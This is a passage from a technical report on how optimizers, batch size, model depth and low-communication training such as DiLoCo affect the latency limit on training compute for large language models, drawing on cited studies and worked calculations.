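Matrix optimizers also complicate communication. AdamW updates each weight separately, so developers can divide its work among chips however they like, but Muon and SOAP need whole matrices. Khona and colleagues give each GPU complete matrices from some of the layers. The GPUs send out the updated weights during the next forward pass, so most of the communication time does not lengthen the step.

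Tensor parallelism makes this harder, because it splits each matrix across GPUs. Developers can copy the whole matrix to every GPU that shares it, or run an all-reduce in every round of Muon's calculation. They can also let each GPU treat its own piece as a separate matrix. This last option adds no communication, but the update differs from the one Muon or SOAP would make for the full matrix. Nvidia's comparison of the two optimizers used this option for both.

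### Fewer tokens or a larger critical batch size?

An optimizer can help in two ways, which have very different effects on the latency wall. It might need fewer tokens than AdamW at every batch size, which reduces the number of steps by the same percentage. Or it might keep using tokens efficiently at batch sizes where AdamW begins to waste them, which means it has a higher critical batch size.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US company Essential AI, provides the best evidence on which of these Muon does. The researchers trained models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and ran fewer tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters. At each batch size, they divided the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach a target loss by the number Muon needed.

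On the trade-off curve of McCandlish and colleagues, this ratio starts at the ratio of the two optimizers' minimum token counts and approaches the ratio of their minimum step counts as the batch size grows. The ratio stays constant if Muon saves tokens without raising the critical batch size, and rises towards twice its starting value if Muon's critical batch size is twice AdamW's.

The ratio was always above 1. It generally rose with batch size for high target losses, which a model reaches early in training, but stayed roughly constant for lower ones. Overall, Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.2. The largest batches were more than ten times the critical batch size that Zhang and colleagues' law gives for that much data, so if Muon had doubled the critical batch size, the ratio should have been much higher. This suggests that Muon mostly saves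 tokens rather than raising the critical batch size.

Shah and colleagues directly measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that wastes no tokens, and found that it was generally larger for Muon. In one test on web text it was 3.5 million tokens for both optimizers, but Muon's token use grew more slowly beyond that point. They warn that a tiny change in the data can change the measured value a lot.

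*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found less of an advantage in a 320-million-parameter model. Muon needed fewer tokens than AdamW at small and moderate batch sizes, but the gap narrowed at the largest ones. Its critical batch size also shrank as momentum gave more weight to past gradients. This may be because averaging past gradients removes some of the noise that a larger batch would remove.

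Dang and colleagues retuned five optimizers at every batch size, which answers Nado and colleagues' objection. Each run used about 1.7 billion tokens, for which Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 390,000 tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012 nats (the unit of loss). At 2 million tokens it came third, behind Muon and 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. For comparison, Muon finished one of Shah and colleagues' longer runs 0.02 nats ahead of AdamW.

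The change in ranking means that a test at one batch size can't identify the best optimizer for another. The study doesn't show how far Shampoo raises the critical batch size, because it compared final losses after training on a fixed number of tokens, not the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed loss.

### Batches of up to 100 million tokens

Khona and colleagues tested much larger batches on mixture-of-experts models. In their longest runs, they trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. They used batches of 25 million tokens with AdamW, and of 25, 50 and 75 million with Muon. The table gives the finished models' average scores, in per cent, on four groups of tests.

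| Test | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

Tripling the batch to 75 million tokens cut the number of steps from about 120,000 to 40,000 with little effect on quality. That batch is nearly six times the size that Zhang and colleagues' law gives for 3 trillion training tokens. In a second comparison, on a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, Muon with 50 million tokens per batch beat AdamW with 25 million by 4.5 points on coding but lost by 3.3 points on mathematics.

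These batches are less extreme for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one. Each token in the 30-billion-parameter model passes through 6 of 128 experts, so with a batch of 75 million tokens the average expert processes only about 3.5 million. The experts hold most of the weights, and only the parts of the model that every token passes through process the full batch.

Khona and colleagues report that AdamW became unstable and gained little from larger batches, while Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens. This result is weaker than it sounds because they transferred learning rates between optimizers and batch sizes by a rule instead of tuning them each time, so AdamW might have done better with its own settings. The larger runs also started with batches of about 2 million tokens and doubled them in stages, while the smaller runs did not. They treat batch size mainly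 as a way to keep GPUs busy and do not measure the critical batch size.

SOAP itself failed at first. To save time, its standard software updates the rotation matrices only about every ten steps and leaves out the latest gradient. With 12.5 million tokens per batch, this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model oscillate before it settled, and an 8-billion-parameter dense model failed to train properly. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the matrices at every step with the current gradient, and a better way of estimating the tables removed the remaining spikes. With these changes, SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon for most of training. However, the fix removes the main shortcut that made SOAP practical, and at the wall the extra work would lengthen the chain of calculations in each step.

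### How far second-order methods could go

The largest reduction in steps comes from a method that nobody would use for a real training run. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how much current optimizers lose by approximating curvature. They used a nearly complete version of the curvature, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss but leaves out that of the model. This curvature is never negative, which avoids one of the problems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph raise.

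The experiments trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters and compared how many steps each optimizer needed to reach a loss of 3.25. Each optimizer used a batch well beyond its critical size, so larger batches would not have reduced the steps further. This minimum step count is what matters at the latency wall. Gauss-Newton took 54 steps and SOAP took 292. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored the links between layers took 78, so most of the gain came from curvature within layers, which Shampoo and SOAP also try to estimate.

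But each of the 54 steps requires many forward and backward passes through the model, one after another. The Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to store, so each step finds the update by running many inner steps of Muon on a simplified copy of the model. For the 150-million-parameter model, each inner step processes about 131,000 tokens and has to wait for the one before. A batch of 10 million tokens would therefore require about 76 inner steps in a row, as many as an ordinary run with 131,000 tokens per batch would need to process the same tokens. In this form the method could not raise the latency wall, and Abreu and colleagues present it as a target for methods that need less computation.

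### What a larger critical batch size would do to the wall

Multiplying the critical batch size by n would raise the limit on training compute by a factor of n² if model depth stayed fixed, or about n^1.6 if depth grew as in the Hoffmann models. The table starts from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit of 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

| Rise in critical batch size | Wall with fixed depth (FLOP) | Wall if depth grows (FLOP) |
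|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10³¹ |
| 5.4 times | 7 × 10³² | 3 × 10³² |
| 10 times | 2 × 10³³ | 9 × 10³² |

The middle row assumes that a practical optimizer could achieve the gain that Gauss-Newton showed over SOAP, and that this gain would stay the same in a model about 3 million times as large as the biggest one Abreu and colleagues tested. No experiment supports the second assumption. Muon's measured saving would raise the wall much less, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, because needing 10% to 15% fewer tokens at every batch size is equivalent to having a run 11% to 18% longer.

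There is little evidence from the largest training runs. The biggest runs in Nvidia's study used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 800 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Each token uses about 32 billion of them and the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This suggests that Muon is practical at close to frontier scale, but a single run with one optimizer can't show whether the critical batch size was higher than it would have been with AdamW.

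## Can models be shallower and wider without losing quality?

Developers can probably make large models somewhat shallower with little loss of quality, but no experiment shows that depth can stay fixed while models grow thousands of times larger. If depth stayed at 120 layers and batches grew as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, the latency wall would rise from about 7 × 10³¹ to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But experiments have found different best shapes even for small models, and models quickly get worse at math when researchers remove some of their layers.

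### What depth does

Each transformer layer takes a token's list of numbers, computes a change and adds it to the list. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block processes the information already in the list.

Depth lets later layers use the results of earlier ones. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could identify France in one layer and look up its capital in a later one. A single layer can't do both, because the second step needs the result of the first.

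The number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width², which gives about 174 billion for GPT-3, with its 96 layers and width of 12,288. Doubling the width would quadruple the parameters without lengthening the chain of computations, because more chips could share each matrix. Quadrupling the number of layers instead would add as many parameters but make the chain four times as long.

Extra width is not always free, because a larger matrix spans more chips, which lengthens every all-reduce in a tree-shaped network.

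### Rules for depth

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how performance depends on a model's shape, so they relied on the trend in the Hoffmann models:

layers = 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27.

This gives 44 layers for a model with 10 billion parameters, 153 for 1 trillion and about 770 for 400 trillion. The curve fits the data closely, but it describes the depths the developers chose, which may not be the best ones. Epoch AI points out that Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether their depths were optimal, and that their results can't be used to estimate how a different depth would affect quality.

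Other developers have made similar choices. The table compares the rule with the depths of six models, all of which have openly released weights except GPT-3 and PaLM. Most of the layer counts come from *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Layers by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 32 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 75 |
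| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 96 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 80 | 96 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 118 | 130 |

PaLM has 77 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B but less than four times as many layers, so developers already put most of the growth into width.

### How much slower growth in depth would raise the wall

Halving the number of layers quadruples the cap. The effect is much larger if depth stops growing altogether while batches continue to grow. Suppose that 4 million tokens is the right batch for a model with 175 billion parameters, that the batch grows as the cube root of the parameter count, and that every model has 120 layers:

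1. The shortest step still takes 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months.
2. The largest model that can get 20 tokens per parameter in that many steps has about 17 quadrillion parameters. Its batch is about 180 million tokens.
3. Training takes 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The result would rise to about 1 × 10³⁵ if the calculation started instead from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's reference point, a batch of 4.2 million tokens for a model with about 50 billion parameters.

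Slowing the growth of depth could have a similar effect to stopping it. The next table keeps the same batch rule and changes only how depth grows. The first two rows start from GPT-3's 96 layers. The third extrapolates from the depths recommended in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020), which rise by about 18 layers for each tenfold increase in parameters.

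| How depth grows | Layers at the wall | Wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to width | about 1,300 | 2.5 × 10³¹ |
| Hoffmann trend | about 920 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| Levine trend | about 170 | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| Fixed | 120 | 3 × 10³⁴ |

The run in the last row needs about 330 quadrillion tokens, some 17 times the top of Epoch AI's estimate for 2030, so a developer would run out of data well before reaching it. Epoch AI also thinks that holding depth roughly constant is a less plausible way past the latency wall than increasing batch sizes faster.

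### Experiments on shape

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss depended almost entirely on the number of parameters, not on their split between depth and width, as long as the model had more than six layers. If that were true at every scale, developers could keep models shallow without losing quality.

Levine and colleagues disputed this with a theoretical argument and experiments on models of 6 to 48 layers. They analysed how well a network can represent dependencies between parts of its input. To make the maths manageable, they removed the non-linear functions and normalisation from the transformer and kept only the way attention connects tokens. They proved that there is a threshold depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. Below this depth, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if its width grows double-exponentially with the deeper network's depth, while above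 it, extra depth and width help about equally.

Their experiments showed the same change from one regime to the other, and also a third regime in which models were so deep that they did worse than shallower, wider ones of the same size. The model size at which each depth became worthwhile grew exponentially with depth, so the best depth rises slowly as models grow. This table compares their recommended depths with the Hoffmann trend and the depths OpenAI chose for the GPT-3 family.

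| Parameters | GPT-3 family (layers) | Hoffmann trend (layers) | Levine and colleagues (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 25 | 42 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 47 | 60 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 96 | 80 |
| 1 trillion | – | 153 | 95 |

By Levine and colleagues' numbers, the small GPT-3 models were too shallow and the largest was too deep. A model with a trillion parameters should have about as many layers as GPT-3 and be roughly two and a half times as wide. This is the most encouraging result for raising the limit that latency puts on training compute, but the last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the models they trained.

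Fahim and Karim recommend even shallower models. They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model with 32 layers had a loss of 2.298, lower than the 2.417 of the model with 64 layers. They attribute this to gradients weakening as they pass back through the layers, so the earliest layers learn little. By their formula, GPT-3 should have had only about 23 layers.

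The evidence for that formula is weak. Fahim and Karim used one random seed and the same learning rate for every shape, and they give two different parameter counts for the 64-layer model (6.38 billion and 7.08 billion). Their best models also exceed the formula's limit on layers. Their best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, while the limit for its width is about 19. Their best 7-billion-parameter model has 32, while the limit for its width is about 20.

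Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *DepthBench*. They trained models of about 400 million parameters in seven shapes, from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 70 layers with a width of 640. They trained every model on 8 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate for each design. With standard layers, the loss rose steadily from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32, so the shallowest shape was best. Levine and colleagues recommend 32 layers for a model of 350 million parameters, so the two studies disagree about standard transformers even at a size both could test.

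Wang and colleagues also tested newer designs that change how layers pass on their results. Hyper-connections keep several running lists for each token and mix them between layers. Attention residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers' outputs to draw on, where a standard layer receives only their sum. With these designs, deeper models did better:

| Design | Loss at 16 layers | Loss at 32 layers |
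|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |

Both new designs kept improving up to 70 layers. If frontier developers adopt them, they will have more incentive to build deeper models, which will bring the latency wall closer. According to Wang and colleagues, frontier models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 already use related designs. The incentive may be weaker in practice, though, because a variant of each design did best at only 20 to 24 layers. The advantage of depth was also less clear for hyper-connections at 1.6 billion parameters, but it persisted for full attention residuals.

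Depth improved results by only about 0.03 nats in these tests, and a 16-layer model with hyper-connections beat every standard model in the comparison. A developer constrained by latency could use hyper-connections in a shallow model and accept the small loss in quality.

Adding layers does not improve every new design. *Sliding Networks* (2026) found that, in another new family of designs, going from 20 to 100 layers at nearly the same model size increased the loss by 1% to 4%. However, it measured loss on training text, and the deeper model did slightly better in one of its other comparisons. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that changing depth and width can also change a model's internal bottlenecks and how it trains, so the number of layers may not explain all of a difference in loss.

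### Would the extra compute produce a better model?

A higher cap is worth little if the shallow model it allows learns less from each operation. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives a formula that can be used to estimate this. It splits the part of the loss that depends on model size into two terms:

size-dependent loss = a/width + b/layers,

where a and b are constants. For a fixed number of parameters, this loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term. The best ratio of width to depth is then the same at every size, so both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. The predicted shapes agree with those of Farseer, a separately designed family of models. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) cautions that existing theory can't justify the common practice of growing width and depth in fixed proportion as the best use of compute.

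Suppose a model at the latency wall starts with the best shape, with a width term of 2 units and a depth term of 1:

1. If the developer halves the layers and keeps the number of parameters, the width grows by a factor of 1.41. The width term falls to 1.41 and the depth term rises to 2. The total rises from 3 to 3.41, or by 14%.
2. Because the chain is half as long, the developer can also double the number of parameters, which makes the model twice as wide as it was at the start. The width term falls to 1 and the depth term stays at 2.
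3. The total is 3 again, so the size-dependent loss has not changed, although training now uses four times the compute.

The model still benefits from training on twice as many tokens. If the data term in the loss is as large as the size term, as in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove falls by about 11%, compared with about 21% normally for four times the compute.

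The formula is much less favourable to a model whose depth never grows, because the depth term then never shrinks. If GPT-3 had the best shape for its size, the 120-layer model with 17 quadrillion parameters would have almost no width term left, but its depth term would be only a fifth smaller than GPT-3's. The 920-layer model at the lower wall of 7 × 10³¹ FLOP would have a depth term about 90% smaller than GPT-3's. It would finish training with about a quarter of the 120-layer model's size-dependent loss, using less than 1/400 of the compute. The 120-layer model would train on more tokens, but this would make up only part of the difference.

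If this formula is right, fixing the depth removes the cap on compute, but the obstacle to better models remains. But the formula conflicts with the tests in which the shallowest standard models did best, and nobody has checked it on models close to this size.

This question is hard to answer partly because existing data provide little evidence about the effect of depth separately from size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to the losses of the Hoffmann models, but depth and width grew together in those models, so we can't easily tell which of the two produced an improvement.

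### Removing layers from trained models

If trained models barely used their later layers, developers could leave them out. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) tested this by deleting layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that removing half the layers in that study had little effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing any layers worsened results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion). The 2024 paper presents this as early evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing facts.

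In experiments mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of the change each layer makes, relative to the size of the list it adds to, drops sharply around the middle of the model. They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected the computation for later tokens. These layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but they seemed to refine the prediction independently of one another.

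The later layers contributed no more to harder mathematics problems than to easier ones, and no more to questions that needed more steps. The researchers also trained linear maps between the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Layers at the same relative position matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth across Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to imitate a reasoning model.

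These findings make shallower models look more feasible, but they don't prove that such models would work. Deleting layers from a finished model also deletes parameters, and the remaining layers never learned to work without the missing ones. A developer would instead train a shallow model from the start, with as many parameters as the deeper one. Csordás and colleagues also found that greater depth predicted better performance among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for other measures of scale, although that correlation can't show that depth was the cause.

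Some of the under-use may come from how developers train models. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, and these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answer, not the text of the question. If better training could make large models use their depth this way, removing layers would reduce quality more than it does today.

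### Shortening the chain without removing layers

Developers can also shorten the chain of sequential operations with parallel blocks, which run attention and the feed-forward block at the same time, as Falcon-180B does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trace the design to GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, and to PaLM.

Parallel blocks can't raise the wall above 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, because that estimate already assumes them.

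The change in order probably does little harm to quality. Levine and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Press and colleagues, who rearranged a transformer to put all the attention before all the feed-forward blocks. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.82, compared with 18.63 for the normal order. The difference was smaller than the variation between random seeds. This suggests that transformers don't depend heavily on alternating the two parts, though the experiment didn't test parallel blocks.

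Whole layers might run side by side too. Csordás and colleagues cite several studies that skipped, swapped or parallelised layers in trained models and found that the models still performed well on most tasks except mathematics. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* suggests this is because many layers act like members of an ensemble whose outputs average out. If the second half of an 80-layer model ran as ten groups of four parallel layers, the chain would shrink from 80 layers to 50 and the cap would rise about 2.5 times.

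But a group of four parallel layers is mathematically the same as one layer with four times as many attention heads and feed-forward units. A developer who trained such a model from scratch would be training a shallower, wider model, and would still have to determine how much depth it needs.

Another approach is to keep the layers in sequence but start them before their inputs are ready. A model with 100 layers could be divided into ten blocks. The chips would guess the input to each block, run all the blocks at once and then correct the guesses. If two rounds were enough, the time spent computing would be that of 20 layers in sequence instead of 100. In the worst case, the correct values would move forward by only one block per round, so the model would need ten rounds and save no time. Each round also adds communication and repeats the arithmetic. Good guesses might be easiest in the second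 half of a model, where each layer changes its input least, but the backward pass would need guesses as well.

### Can written-out reasoning replace depth?

The main argument for depth is that some problems have steps that must happen in order. A calculation with 50 dependent steps needs a long chain of computation, and a transformer that answers immediately can carry out that chain only through its layers.

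In principle, developers could train a shallow model and let it make up for the missing depth by writing out its reasoning when people use it. Each new token passes through all the layers and can use everything written before it, so a 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens performs 4,000 layer computations in a row before it answers. When developers train the model on existing text, the chips can process the whole sequence in one pass because the tokens are already there. Worked solutions in the training text therefore don't lengthen the chain of sequential computations in a training step.

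Csordás and colleagues describe two limits on substituting written steps for layers. The model has to express its intermediate results as words or symbols, which hold less information than the lists of numbers passed between layers. It also learns to write out steps only where its training data includes them, and people rarely write out routine arithmetic.

The pruning experiments suggest a third limit, which is that writing out reasoning does not make up for lost layers, at least in models that had learned to rely on their full depth. Models usually solve GSM8K problems by writing out their steps, but their scores still fell as soon as they lost layers. On MMLU, pruning had about the same effect whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first.

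Reinforcement learning adds sequential work to training because the model has to generate its own attempts token by token. A shallower model would produce each token faster, but if halving the depth doubled the number of tokens needed to reach the same answer, the time between updates would not get shorter.

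## Can training avoid waiting for every step to finish?

Groups of chips can train for dozens of steps without waiting for one another, and models of up to about 10 billion parameters lose little quality when trained this way. This does not remove the latency wall, because each group must still pass its tokens through every layer in order. It raises the limit on training compute only if all the groups together can make good use of more tokens per step than one synchronised batch could, and the evidence for that is weak.

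Developers can loosen the synchronisation by letting several copies of the model train separately and combining them from time to time, or by letting chips apply updates computed from slightly outdated weights.

### One round of DiLoCo

In local SGD, the simplest version of separate training, each copy of the model (a replica) takes several steps on its own data, and the chips then average the replicas' weights. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, replaces the plain average with a second optimizer. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. Suppose four replicas share a batch of 4 million tokens and synchronise every 30 steps:

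1. All four replicas start from the same global weights.
2. Each replica processes 1 million tokens and updates its own weights with AdamW. It does this 30 times, with new tokens each time, without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the global weights. If one weight started at 10 and the replicas finished at 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6, the differences are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.
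4. An all-reduce averages the differences, which gives 0.7.
5. An outer optimizer treats this average as a gradient. With an outer learning rate of 0.8, it moves the weight by 0.56, to 9.44. It also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.
6. Every replica copies the new global weights and starts the next round.

The round processes 120 million tokens and exchanges weights once. Ordinary data parallelism would exchange gradients 30 times.

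Skipping exchanges between replicas does not change the number of steps that must run in a row. If M replicas each process b tokens per step, the formula in *DistP* (2026) gives the same number of steps as a synchronous run with a batch of M × b tokens. Skipping exchanges also saves very little time within one site, because data parallelism adds only about two network delays to a step, while a step at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's wall contains 400 multiplications in a row.

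### What the replicas cost

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. They used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary data-parallel training.

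| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Every run used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the harm from using replicas appears as a higher loss, not as extra tokens. The study's formula for ordinary training, in which loss falls as the 0.095 power of model size, can roughly convert that higher loss into an equivalent model size. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight replicas reached about the same loss as ordinary training of a model with 11% fewer parameters on 11% fewer tokens. At 35 million parameters, the equivalent model was a third smaller.

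The penalty shrank steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters. With four replicas, it did not shrink further between 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, though the researchers had not tuned those runs individually. The pattern also held when they trained on 4 or 16 times as many tokens per parameter.

Synchronising less often usually makes the result worse because the replicas drift apart and their average approximates synchronised training less well, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that long intervals harmed larger models less. In *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025), Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues tested methods of this kind on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The methods needed more tokens to reach a given loss but finished sooner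 in simulations of slow networks.

### Can replicas share a larger batch?

Charles and colleagues found that the total batch size with the lowest loss was larger for DiLoCo than for ordinary training, and that it grew with the number of replicas:

best total batch = 0.00709 × N^0.47 × M^0.34,

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. For ordinary training, the formula is 0.226 × N^0.28. These constants give sensible results only if the batch is counted in sequences, which were up to 2,048 tokens long. On that reading, the formulas give these batches for a 10-billion-parameter model:

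| Training method | Total batch (tokens) | Batch per replica (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 0.3 million | – |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 0.7 million | 0.7 million |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 1.5 million | 0.2 million |

Much of the increase doesn't require parallel replicas. DiLoCo with one replica is ordinary training plus a momentum step every 30 steps, and it more than doubles the best batch size. Going from one replica to eight doubles it again. If a doubling of the best batch size carried over to the latency wall, it would raise the wall three- to fourfold.

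But even the largest batch in the table is smaller than ordinary training can use. The law of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 3.6 million tokens for this model and its 200 billion training tokens. The two studies used different criteria: Charles and colleagues looked for the batch size with the lowest loss on a fixed number of tokens, while Zhang and colleagues accepted 20% more tokens in return for fewer steps. At the wall, steps are scarcer than tokens, so DiLoCo should be compared with ordinary training at very large batches.

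Charles and colleagues compared ordinary training with DiLoCo on small models. As the total batch grew, ordinary training fell behind DiLoCo with two and four replicas, and eventually behind DiLoCo with eight. This is the best evidence that replicas can use more tokens per step.

Other results are less encouraging. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested whether DiLoCo could keep the benefits of small batches during large-batch training. It started from models that had already seen their data two or four times, and found no consistent improvement over ordinary training with the same number of steps. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified DiLoCo that uses plain gradient descent for both optimizers, and finds that several replicas produce more noise than one at the same total batch size.

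A larger test at Google was also inconclusive on this point. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four replicas and raised the number to 16 for half of the run's computation. The average score on text tests was 60.7, compared with 60.6 without the increase. Ordinary synchronous training with the same increase in batch size scored 60.4, compared with 60.1, so the larger batch was evidently still small enough for a synchronous run to use.

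Adding replicas also shrinks each one's share of the batch, which makes its gradients noisier. A different inner optimizer may help. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) cites earlier work in which replicas using Muon produced updates that agreed better in direction as the number of replicas grew.

If the formulas of Charles and colleagues held for 1,000 replicas, far more than the eight they tested, the best total batch would be about ten times as large as with one replica, which would raise the wall 40-fold to 110-fold. However, their formula for loss implies an 8% penalty, roughly what a developer would lose by training a model less than half the size. The net gain would still be large, but this estimate extrapolates both the number of replicas and the size of the model.

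### Updates from outdated weights

Asynchronous training lets chips start a step before the previous one has finished. A chip reads the weights, computes a gradient and applies it, even if the gradient is stale because other chips have changed the weights in the meantime.

The earlier one-parameter example, with a loss of (w − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.4, shows how out-of-date gradients slow training. If every gradient is one step out of date, w goes from 0 to 2.4, 4.8 and 5.28, then turns back and overshoots 3 again on the way down. The distance from 3 shrinks by only about 11% per step on average, compared with 80% without the delay.

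A smaller learning rate prevents the overshooting but slows training. In this example, training is stable at any learning rate below 1 if the gradients are up to date, below 0.5 if they are one step old and below about 0.075 if they are ten steps old. A ten-step delay lets chips work on eleven updates at once, but each update must be about 13 times smaller, so overlapping them doesn't speed up training.

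Stale gradients do much less harm when the learning rate is small, because the weights barely move during the delay. But in that case the chips could have averaged the same gradients into one larger batch, so asynchronous training faces roughly the same limit as using a larger batch.

Douillard and colleagues trace asynchronous training back to methods such as Hogwild! (2011), in which processors update shared weights without locking them, and a 2012 system that collects gradients on a central server. A 2016 method adjusts the learning rate according to how stale each gradient is.

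Decoupled DiLoCo is asynchronous but avoids stale gradients because each replica computes gradients on its own current weights. The system divides the weights into 24 fragments, and at every step each replica sends one fragment to a central server. The server combines the copies it has received and returns the result about two steps later, while the replicas keep training. With eight replicas, dense models with 2 billion, 5 billion and 9 billion parameters matched conventionally trained models on text and vision tests.

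Some waiting still turned out to be useful. The researchers ran eight replicas on two generations of Google's chips, which worked at different speeds:

| Rule for the server | Chip time spent on useful work | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one replica | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

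The brief wait cost no chip time because the replicas went on training in the background.

The clearest benefit of Decoupled DiLoCo is that a broken chip stops only its own replica. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year. With 2.4 million chips, about as many as in the worked example at the efficient-scaling limit, a chip fails every 13 seconds. Ordinary training that can continue on the remaining chips spends 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 80% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas and 86% with 16. This could make a very large run practical, but it doesn't change the minimum time per step.

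### Sites thousands of kilometres apart

Developers may want to spread a run over several sites because no single site has enough electrical power. Light then takes a noticeable time to travel between them. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting the main US data-centre hubs, which it calls a high-end estimate of the distance:

1. At the speed of light in fibre, one trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds.
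2. An all-reduce needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds.
3. A 300-day run therefore has room for about 240 million steps.
4. With 60 million tokens per batch, the run can process about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens.
5. Under the Chinchilla rule, this allows a model with about 700 trillion parameters and about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP of training compute.

This happens to match Epoch AI's within-node estimate for a single site. Both calculations allow about a tenth of a second per step, one for the trip around the loop and the other for the delays inside the layers. A run across these sites would incur both, because the gradients are complete only after the backward pass. Adding the two delays lowers the cap to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

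Synchronising less often spreads the 110 milliseconds over many steps. The next table keeps the batch at 60 million tokens and assumes that the replicas lose no quality. The last column includes Epoch AI's within-node delay of 120 microseconds per layer.

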